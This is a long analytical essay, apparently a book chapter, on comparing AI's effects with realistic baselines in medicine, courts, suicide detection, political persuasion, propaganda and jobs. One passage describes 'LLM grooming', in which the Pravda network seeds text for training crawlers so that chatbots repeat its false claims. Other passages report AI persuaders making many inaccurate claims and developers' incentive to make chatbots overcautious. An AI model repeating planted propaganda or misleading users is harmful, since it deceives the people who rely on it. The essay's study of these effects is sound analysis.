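These models are now more than two years old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests. They are unsure whether this would help real users, and their trial can't show whether it would. A newer model might ask better questions that draw out the missing symptoms. The participants were also pretending to be ill, so they had less reason to keep asking than somebody in pain, and the scenarios mostly involved familiar conditions that a web search handles fairly well. The trial had no group who saw a doctor, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots gave better or worse advice than a doctor would have.

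The gap between the model alone and the person with the model probably matters outside this trial too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. A hospital that buys an AI because it beat doctors in a test may see very little of that advantage if its doctors use it as an assistant.

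### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The best example of a comparison with the person actually available comes from Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to review a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

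These improvements are much smaller than MAI-DxO's, but they come from real patients and the clinicians those patients would have seen anyway. The reviewers worked from the records, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. It also can't show how the AI would perform without a clinician, or whether a hospital full of specialists would benefit.

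Penda had also prepared for years. It had already used a simpler system that gave reminders from decision trees, and then an earlier assistant based on a language model. It worked with its clinicians so that the newer tool would give alerts at the right moments, but not so many that clinicians would ignore them. A clinic that used the same model without this preparation might benefit less.

Penda's results also show that extra AI activity can reduce harm. No colleague would have sat in on every visit to check the notes, so the AI's checks didn't replace human ones. The clinicians saw their patients as before and made fewer mistakes.

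### What people would have done otherwise

Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which one in six American adults said they used AI chatbots for health information at least once a month. That is more than 40 million people, but the figure doesn't show what the chatbots replaced.

If a woman with a rash asks a chatbot instead of seeing her doctor, the doctor is the right baseline. If she asks on Sunday night and sees the doctor on Monday, the chatbot has replaced a web search or a night of worrying. It should then be judged by whether she arrives better informed or convinced of the wrong diagnosis. If she asks after the appointment because she didn't understand what the doctor said, she might otherwise have stopped taking her tablets.

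The control group in Bean and colleagues' trial mostly searched the web or trusted their own judgment, which gives some idea of what people do when they first notice symptoms. But the participants couldn't make an appointment, so the trial can't show how many would have gone to a doctor instead. A better survey would ask people whether they could have seen a doctor the week they last consulted a chatbot, and what they did after consulting it. Their answers would still be guesses, like those of Vinted's customers.

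Chatbots could also send more people to doctors. Bean and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to make cautious chatbots that often recommend a doctor or an emergency department, which could overwhelm health services. They found no significant evidence of this in their trial. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, so at least some extra visits would be justified.

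### Going to court without a lawyer

For people with little money and a legal problem, the realistic alternative to AI is often no help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Well before chatbots spread, a National Center for State Courts study of civil cases in ten large urban counties found that at least one side had no lawyer in about three-quarters of the cases.

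In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Any competent lawyer would have done better. But a tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer may lose automatically if she files no reply, and a clumsy reply written with ChatGPT's help could get her a hearing. If it cites invented decisions, it could also damage her case and waste the court's time. Whether she is better off using ChatGPT depends on how often each outcome occurs, which comparing her reply with a lawyer's won't show.

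Court records can show how many people file without a lawyer, as *self-represented litigants*, but a rise in that number is hard to interpret. Suppose these litigants brought 1,000 cases a year in some court before chatbots and now bring 1,400. If lawyers now bring 400 fewer, people have probably replaced their lawyers with AI, and the average lawyer is the right baseline. If lawyers bring as many as before, the 400 cases are new. They may come from people who would have given up without AI, or from a rise in evictions or unpaid debts unrelated to AI. Comparing types of case where chatbots are very useful with types where they are not, over the same years, would help separate these two explanations.

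Suppose the 400 cases exist only because of AI, and 120 of the people who bring them win. Those 120 get something the law entitled them to and that they would otherwise have gone without. The other 280 lose, after their opponents have spent time and money answering them. If the court can decide only 1,200 cases a year, it also falls behind by 200 cases each year. After three years it has a backlog of 600 cases, or six months' work, and everyone waits longer, including people who did not use AI.

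A fair assessment of the 400 cases would include both the 120 wins and the queue. Those wins are a good reason for the court to hire more staff. The number of cases may understate the extra work, because AI also makes it easier to file twenty motions in a case instead of two. To measure the effect, a court should record who filed each case, how many hours it took and how it ended.

### Signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations

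Rare kinds of conversation happen often on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI described these conversations as extremely rare, but ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

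The 0.15% is a share of people in a single week, and adding up the weeks would count many people repeatedly. It does not measure how many people attempted suicide or died. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

OpenAI's detection system also makes mistakes, which matter a great deal when what it looks for is so rare. Suppose 800,000 of 800 million users, or 0.1%, really show such signs. If the system finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everybody else, it flags 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 wrongly. The total, 1.2 million, matches the estimate, even though nearly half of those flagged don't show the signs and the system has missed 160,000 people who do. OpenAI acknowledges having to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but doesn't say how many.

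The low rate measures how many users show signs of distress, not how ChatGPT affects them, so it is no reason to think the effect is small. If ChatGPT's replies made a suicide attempt more likely for one in 10,000 of the people flagged, that would still be 120 people a week.

The large total doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, either. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 3.8 million American adults, or about 1.5%, made a suicide plan in 2022. If each of them spent five weeks of the year planning, about 0.14% would have been doing so in any given week, which is close to OpenAI's figure. If each spent one week, the share would have been about 0.03%. So ordinary levels of distress could account for much or all of the total. But the comparison is too rough to rule out that ChatGPT makes some people worse, because its users live all over the world and people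 in distress may be more likely than others to confide in it.

To judge ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know what these people would have done without it. A trained crisis counsellor would be the expert baseline, but many people write to a chatbot when nobody they know is awake. A reply that falls short of a counsellor's could still help someone who would otherwise have told no one, but a reply that encourages someone to act is worse than no reply.

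OpenAI compared versions of its own models. Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. In an automated test, 91% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. These are real improvements, but they don't show how the replies compare with a friend's or with getting no reply at all. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million also wouldn't give a sound estimate of the number of bad replies, because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to go wrong.

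OpenAI could learn more by giving an update to a random half of its users a few weeks early, then comparing how many people in each half follow a link to a crisis line. That would measure only the effect of the update. To measure the effect of ChatGPT itself, researchers would have to compare people who have access to a chatbot with similar people who don't.

Even a reliable estimate of a chatbot's average effect on users would not show how it affected a particular user. The Australian Psychological Society mentions a family who allege that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. To decide whether they are right, a court would have to examine his conversations and the rest of his life.

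## Persuasion per message and persuasion in total

Comparing an AI-written message with a human-written one covers only one of the three quantities that determine how much persuasion happens altogether:

total persuasion = effect on each person × number of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

The number of people reached is a form of exposure. If 20,000 people each have a conversation that moves them 10 points up a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, and 40% of the shift remains on polling day, the total remaining shift is 80,000 points. An advertisement that moves each viewer by only 0.1 points has the same total effect if 2 million people see it and the shift fades at the same rate.

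### The effect of one conversation

Some experiments compare AI with a human persuader. Others compare it with no persuasive message, which shows how much the AI changes people's minds but not whether a person could have done as well.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) put 900 people into ten-minute online debates on questions such as school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of a participant moving towards the opponent's side by 81%, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily be chance. Human opponents gained nothing measurable from the details.

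Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) fixes a calculation error in that paper. The direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal details is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). So the trial shows that GPT-4 with the details beat people, but not that the details were the reason.

Salvi's human debaters had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave human persuaders a financial incentive, and the language model was still more persuasive.

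The largest experiments had no human persuaders. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points out of 100. Telling the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence worked best, while tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a related study in which brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. That study did not test whether chatbots persuade voters better than people do.

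*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team with several of the same members, added strong human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the change in agreement, in points out of 100, compared with people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

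| Human persuaders | Effect of talking to them | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. No human persuader did better than the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

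The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

This probably explains why an earlier experiment found no AI advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for immigrant students, and with real campaign advertisements on three issues. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos, but they typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as much as the 2026 models wrote in one reply. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes much of the disagreement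 between studies to differences in context.

Studies also disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Those experiments were far larger, so their result deserves more weight.

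AI was also better at persuading people to give small amounts of money. In the last of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21p, while the canvassers increased it by 7p. This doesn't show what would happen with a monthly donation or a vote.

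### How much of the effect lasts

Three of these teams contacted participants again later. The table shows how much of the original shift in opinion remained.

| Trial | Time since the conversation or video | Left of AI's effect | Left of the human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, first study | Five weeks | 57% | 56% |
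| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | 14% | 5% |

The trials used different questions, so the rows can't be read as a single curve. In the last row, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The effect on donations was also gone when the team offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

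A conversation ten months before an election therefore has about a seventh of the effect on the vote of one held the day before. A campaign could talk to people again, but Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

### Cheap production and scarce attention

Propaganda used to need a lot of staff. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the Russian operation during the 2016 US election, which at its height had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, or two or three per person. Their posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook.

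AI removes much of that work. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied articles word for word from other sites until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant and to rate which ones were worth using. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busiest earlier period, and it covered more topics. In a survey of 880 American adults, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

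Here the effect per article stayed the same while the number of articles more than doubled, so a per-message comparison would have shown no cause for concern. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people. The survey's baseline was also articles the site had taken from others, mostly partisan outlets, so the survey doesn't compare AI with propagandists writing from scratch.

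More articles don't necessarily bring more readers, and the study didn't measure how many people read the site. DC Weekly had its greatest success with a handful of invented stories that tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the many ordinary articles probably made the site look genuine. If so, AI made it easier to look genuine, but the site's reach still depended on whether a few stories spread.

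Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. One of their reasons, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, is that most people don't pay attention to such messages. An organisation that already produces more articles than people read gains little from producing them more cheaply.

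Tappin (2025) adds in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If one post reaches 100 times as many people as another, the second would have to be 100 times as persuasive to have the same total effect. The AI in the 2026 experiments was less than three times as persuasive as a random member of the public.

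The two arguments apply to different organisations. A state with 400 employees and a large advertising budget can easily produce content but struggles to get people to look at it. A group of three volunteers may have had an audience but no time to write. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve, and think AI will most help organisations that lacked the capacity to produce content.

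### The cost of persuading a voter

In Chen and colleagues' first study, both the chatbot and the video raised support for a policy by about five percentage points after five weeks, so roughly 20 conversations produced one extra supporter. The researchers spent about $200 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. Running the model cost another five cents per conversation. The cost per extra supporter, whom they count as a vote, was $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered it to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, lowered it to $48.

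For ordinary campaigning, Chen and colleagues used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. People see these while waiting for something else, so the effect should be much smaller than in a survey that tells them to pay attention. The researchers assumed it was 1% as large, or 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand views, each extra supporter cost $100, so the chatbot looked cheaper.

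That result depends heavily on the 1%, which was the lowest answer from 12 academics and campaign professionals. Their median answer was 14%. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per extra supporter, and the chatbot would cost seven to ten times as much. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbot works as well outside the survey as in it, although the people who answered the Meta advertisements seemed less willing to engage than the survey's participants.

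Reaching enough people is a bigger difficulty. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Multiplying that rate by the five-point effect gives about 0.044 points for each person who saw the invitation, slightly less than the video advertisement even on the 1% assumption. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the invitation to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Recruiting through Prolific costs less per vote, but its roughly 110,000 American users would yield only 5,500 votes.

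Newer models would change this less than their persuasiveness suggests. Doubling the lasting effect would cut the $74 to $37, but the 2026 models won by writing about 1,900 words per conversation to people paid around £12 an hour to take part. Few people who click on an advertisement will read that much political argument without being paid.

Cheaper AI wouldn't reduce the cost much either, since the model accounts for little more than 1% of the $3.68 spent on each conversation and the rest pays for people's attention. A campaign that already pays people to chat would save much more by using AI. A canvasser on £15 an hour would add about £3.50 to the cost of a 14-minute conversation, roughly as much as it costs to find the voter, so replacing the canvasser with AI would cut the total cost by about half.

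### What the conversation replaces

The effect of an AI conversation also depends on what would have happened without it. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin notes that a persuasive chatbot's effect is consistently large compared with no persuasion, smaller compared with a written message, and uncertain compared with a video advertisement. The 2026 experiments have since provided evidence on canvassers.

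Suppose a campaign's canvassers talk to 10,000 voters and move each by 7 points, and an AI would move each by 13. Replacing the canvassers raises the total from 70,000 points to 130,000. If the AI talks instead to 100,000 people whom nobody would have contacted, it adds 1.3 million points, over 20 times the gain from replacing canvassers.

If the persuasion is harmful and an AI moves people 13 points where a canvasser moves them 7, the break-even displacement ratio is almost 1.9, meaning each AI conversation would have to replace almost 1.9 human ones to keep the total harm from rising. Replacing human conversations one for one would therefore increase the harm.

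Persuasion isn't always harmful. A charity that raises more money with true statements has done nothing wrong, and Tappin points out that ordinary political advertising is full of spin. A better measure of harm is the number of false claims people hear. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. The AI made under six claims per conversation on average, with 16% inaccurate, but the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions made about 22, with 30% inaccurate.

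An AI can also be more accurate than a person and still make more false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the elite debaters, before coaching, made about three. If a debater got 20% of those wrong, the listener would hear 0.6 false claims on average. An AI that got 5% wrong would make nearly two. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false, so they are a poor safeguard. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the number of false claims depends a good deal on which model a campaign uses.

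People who ask a chatbot a political question out of curiosity are often using it in place of a web search or a news article. Tappin describes experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. Comparisons with reading expert sources gave mixed results. The experiments mostly used older models, but they suggest that chatbots help people who would otherwise have looked nothing up and make much less difference to people who would have searched anyway.

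### Rival campaigns

If both sides in an election use equally persuasive AI on the same voters, the effects on the result should roughly cancel out. The voter study reported by Science News gives this some support, since chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris voters towards him and chatbots arguing for Harris moved Trump voters towards her.

Opposing campaigns cancel out only to the extent that they are balanced. If one side holds 3 million conversations and the other holds 2 million with similar voters, the net effect is that of 1 million conversations for the larger side. The side that talks to people later also loses less of its effect before polling day. Many contests have only one organised side. For example, a company that wants a planning rule changed may meet no opposition because residents have never heard of the proposal.

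False claims add up even when the two sides' persuasion cancels out. If each side tells a voter two falsehoods, she has heard four, even if her vote doesn't change. Both campaigns have also paid for conversations that didn't change the result, yet neither can safely stop while the other continues.

Even if all campaigns had equal access to the models, the companies that build them would still have power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. A small bias of that kind would affect every campaign that used the model.

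### Assistants that people already use

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such conversations can shift people's political views. The argument about attention assumes that a persuader has to find people and get them to talk, which the developers of popular AI assistants have already done.

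Suppose 40 million people discuss politics with the same assistant, and a slant in its answers moves each of them by 0.4 points. The total would be 16 million points, more than the 14.3 million that Chen and colleagues' 1.1 million recruited conversations would produce at 13 points each. A slant this small could easily go unnoticed, because many of the estimates in the 2026 experiments have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. It could also be accidental, since a developer might not know that its model leans one way on a question.

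Part of this influence would replace that of newspapers and websites, which have their own slants. But newspapers lean in different directions, so their effects partly offset each other across the population. An assistant's slant pushes all its users the same way, like an error shared by a fleet of cars. Telling users that they are talking to an AI may not reduce its influence. In Chen and colleagues' first study, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

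Outsiders may be able to use assistants to reach people too. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes huge amounts of material on sites that are awkward for people to read. Researchers quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* think the sites are meant for the software that collects text for search engines and for training language models, and they call the technique "LLM grooming". An audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

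The 33% applies to the audit's own tests, not to ordinary answers, and most users never ask about the network's stories. But the result weakens the claim that extra propaganda has no effect without extra readers. If an assistant picks up an article that no person has read and repeats it to someone who asks about Ukraine, the propagandist has reached that person without first attracting them to the article.

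## Jobs: when cheaper work means more workers

Growth in activity adds emissions, errors and false claims, but it can save jobs. The calculation has the same form as the one for errors:

employment = output × labour per unit of output

Suppose AI halves the labour a translation agency needs per page, and customers respond to the lower price by ordering 50% more pages. Employment falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its old level, so a quarter of the jobs disappear. The agency would have to sell twice as many pages to keep them all. In general, if AI saves a fraction s of the labour per unit, output must grow by s/(1 − s) for employment to break even. The same formula applies to energy, but here growth above the break-even point is better because it adds jobs.

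The table shows what happens to the agency's jobs and emissions, assuming that AI also cuts emissions per page by 40%.

| Pages ordered | Employment | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −50% | −40% |
| Up 50% | −25% | −10% |
| Doubled | unchanged | +20% |
| Tripled | +50% | +80% |

No row shows emissions falling with all the jobs kept. That would require AI to save a larger share of the emissions than of the labour. People who defend AI on both counts therefore need to be careful, because the claim that AI saves a writer's emissions assumes that she stops writing the page, while the claim that AI eliminates no jobs assumes that she keeps working. AI tasks that nobody would otherwise have done eliminate no jobs, but all their emissions are extra.

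How much output grows depends on the elasticity of demand. If labour is the only cost and the price falls in step with it, employment rises only if the elasticity is above 1, as explained in "Rebound and the Jevons paradox". If wages are only half the price, halving the labour needed per unit cuts the price by a quarter, and the elasticity has to be above 2.4 for employment to rise. It has to be higher still if the firm keeps some of the saving as profit.

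### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Most economists who study automation now treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which machines can take over. In *Automation and New Tasks*, published in 2019, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how this changes the demand for labour:

- The *displacement effect* is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people did.
- The *productivity effect* is the extra demand for labour that comes from cheaper production. Customers buy more of the product, so the firm needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do, and customers may spend what they save on other things that people make.
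- The *reinstatement effect* is the demand for labour in new tasks that people do better than machines, such as software testing after the arrival of computers.

Suppose 100 people handle insurance claims, and their work divides evenly into ten tasks. If AI takes over four of the tasks, the insurer needs 60 people. Cheaper claims handling lets it cut premiums and sell 20% more policies, so it needs 72. It also needs people to check the AI's decisions and hear appeals, which takes as much time per claim as two of the old tasks. That adds 24 people, for a total of 96. A forecast based only on the four lost tasks would have been 36 jobs too low.

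Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these effects in the United States from changes in labour's share of each industry's income. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labour by about 0.5% a year, and new tasks raised it by nearly as much. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by about 0.7% a year, while new tasks raised it by only half as much. The method is indirect, so anything else that cut labour's share, such as weaker unions, could make automation's effect look larger than it was.

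Their model also shows that a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. If an automated phone line is barely cheaper than the people it replaces, those people still lose their jobs, but prices hardly fall and there is little new demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". An AI that did the same tasks at a hundredth of the cost would at least make customers much better off, but it would probably also take over more tasks.

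*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reviews this research and points out that you can't tell a machine's net effect on jobs or wages from its productivity alone.

### Industries that grew and then shrank

In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen studied the American textile, steel and car industries. In each, employment rose for decades while machines reduced the labour needed per unit, then fell as the machines kept improving. During the nineteenth century, automation removed about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew.

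Bessen attributes this to a change in demand. In the early nineteenth century, cloth was so expensive that many people owned only one set of clothes. When it became cheaper, they bought a second set, and later curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century, most Americans had full wardrobes, so further price cuts did little to increase sales. He estimated that demand in all three industries was highly elastic at first and very inelastic by the end.

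The invented figures below show how this produces a rise and then a fall. From each row to the next, the labour per unit halves and the price falls in proportion.

| Labour per unit | Units sold | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 160 |
| 8 | 40 | 320 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 130 | 260 |
| 1 | 140 | 140 |

The machines improve at the same rate throughout, but the first three rows alone might suggest that automation creates jobs, and the last three that it destroys them.

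Imports, as well as saturated demand, cost many American textile, steel and car workers their jobs. The history is little comfort to anyone whose industry is near the end of the sequence. But it suggests asking, about any work that AI makes cheaper, how much more of it people would want at a tenth of the price.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that software would soon outperform doctors at interpreting scans, and he called for radiologist training to stop. Radiologists are still in demand a decade later, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The New York Times also reported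 in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

Radiology, which people often cite as proof that cheaper work creates jobs, may be a poor example because AI may not have reduced the labour per scan by much. *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) quotes Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, as saying that "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down", because radiologists have to check which of the software's findings are real. Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job, which includes advising other doctors, supervising scans, performing procedures and talking to patients.

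The number of scans has grown for reasons that have little to do with AI. Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) reports that CT and MRI use among Medicare patients has risen substantially since 2016, and that patients wait much longer for someone to interpret their scans than they did a decade ago. The institute was responding to a *JAMA Health Forum* article that relied heavily on data from 2003 to 2016 and claimed that the United States had met demand without more radiologists because imaging had declined. The American College of Radiology founded the institute, so the institute has some interest in showing that the country needs more radiologists, but its objection to the old data is sound.

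The forecast failed mainly because AI did not do the whole job, and an ageing population needed more scans. Radiology will be a better test of demand when software reads many scans without a doctor. Even then, the backlog would protect jobs for a while. If AI let every radiologist read 20% more scans, hospitals could use the extra capacity to shorten their queues, even if prices did not fall and attract more patients.

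### Call centres

Call centres are a harder case, because AI can sometimes handle an entire conversation. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after falling in none of the previous 62, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries, around the time AI chatbots spread.

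Official American figures are consistent with this. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, reports that the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000. It adds that the consultancy WDGC thinks the true fall is larger. Between 30% and 45% of American contact-centre staff leave every year, so a company can cut its workforce by 5% without dismissing anyone, by replacing fewer of those who go.

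The Philippines seems to show the opposite. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that employment in the country's contact-centre and business-process segment rose by about 60,000 in 2025, or 3.7%, to 1.68 million. In *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, Ayeng (2026) reports that the industry association credits AI with a positive effect on the sector.

The two trends are compatible if companies are moving work from expensive countries to cheaper ones. Rogelberg (2026) reported in August, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, that American firms were still hiring cheap labour abroad. A job that moves from Ohio to Manila counts as growth in the Philippines and a loss in the United States, so only a wider total can show whether there is more work. Revelio Labs' global total fell, and it found that call-centre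 employment had stalled or declined across middle-income countries while other office work there kept growing. Its headcounts rely heavily on online professional profiles, which may miss many call-centre workers. The industry association has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits.

Growth in total jobs doesn't show that AI displaced nobody, because hiring might have been faster without it, as The Straits Times points out. The article cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate each problem needs 13% less labour, and work has to grow by 15% to keep everyone employed. If every agent in the Philippines had gained that much in 2025, the industry would have handled about 19% more work with its 3.7% more people. The amount of work probably grew much more slowly, so most agents must have gained less.

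*Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a post on an online forum, argues that the number of calls is fixed ("there really is a lump of calls to answer") and that AI agents will answer them for pennies each, when calls answered by people cost $2 to $10. A fixed number is plausible for complaints, since people make them only when something has gone wrong. But many companies currently discourage calls with long queues and hidden phone numbers, so demand may be much higher than the present number of calls suggests.

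However, growth in demand preserves jobs only where each unit of work still needs some human labour. In the translation example, every new page needed half as much human labour as before. If AI handles calls from beginning to end, even ten times as many calls will not create a job.

### Software developers and translators

Software seems to be in the early part of Bessen's sequence, when demand is elastic, because companies can nearly always think of another feature to build. Merged code per engineer rose 67% at Anthropic, which means that the same amount of code took about 40% less labour. The company would have to want 67% more code to keep the same number of engineers busy.

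Employment figures differ widely by age and type of work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By mid-2025, firms in their sample employed nearly a fifth fewer software developers aged 22 to 25 than at the peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had held up. The Washington Post found in national survey data that the number of computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, fell by more than a quarter between 2023 and 2025. The much larger group classed as software developers, who also decide what to build, hardly shrank.

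Those figures mostly predate AI agents that can complete a day's programming on their own. They also start from a peak, just after technology companies hired unusually many people. So they don't show whether demand for software will grow as fast as the tools of 2026 increase programmers' output.

Translators have worked alongside good, free machine translation for longer than anybody else. The United States had 11% more interpreters and translators in 2023 than in 2020, according to census data reported by NPR in 2024. But *Lost in Translation* (2025), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, compared American regions and found that translator numbers grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. It estimated that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

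Both results can be true, because globalisation and immigration raised the demand for translation while software met part of it. We can learn little from the total about pay or quality of work. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI. The respondents were mostly literary translators and chose whether to answer, so the figure won't be typical of all translators.

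### Young workers in exposed jobs

Single occupations can mislead, so several teams have looked at whole economies. Economists call an occupation *exposed* to AI if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks. (This is a different meaning from exposure to errors.)

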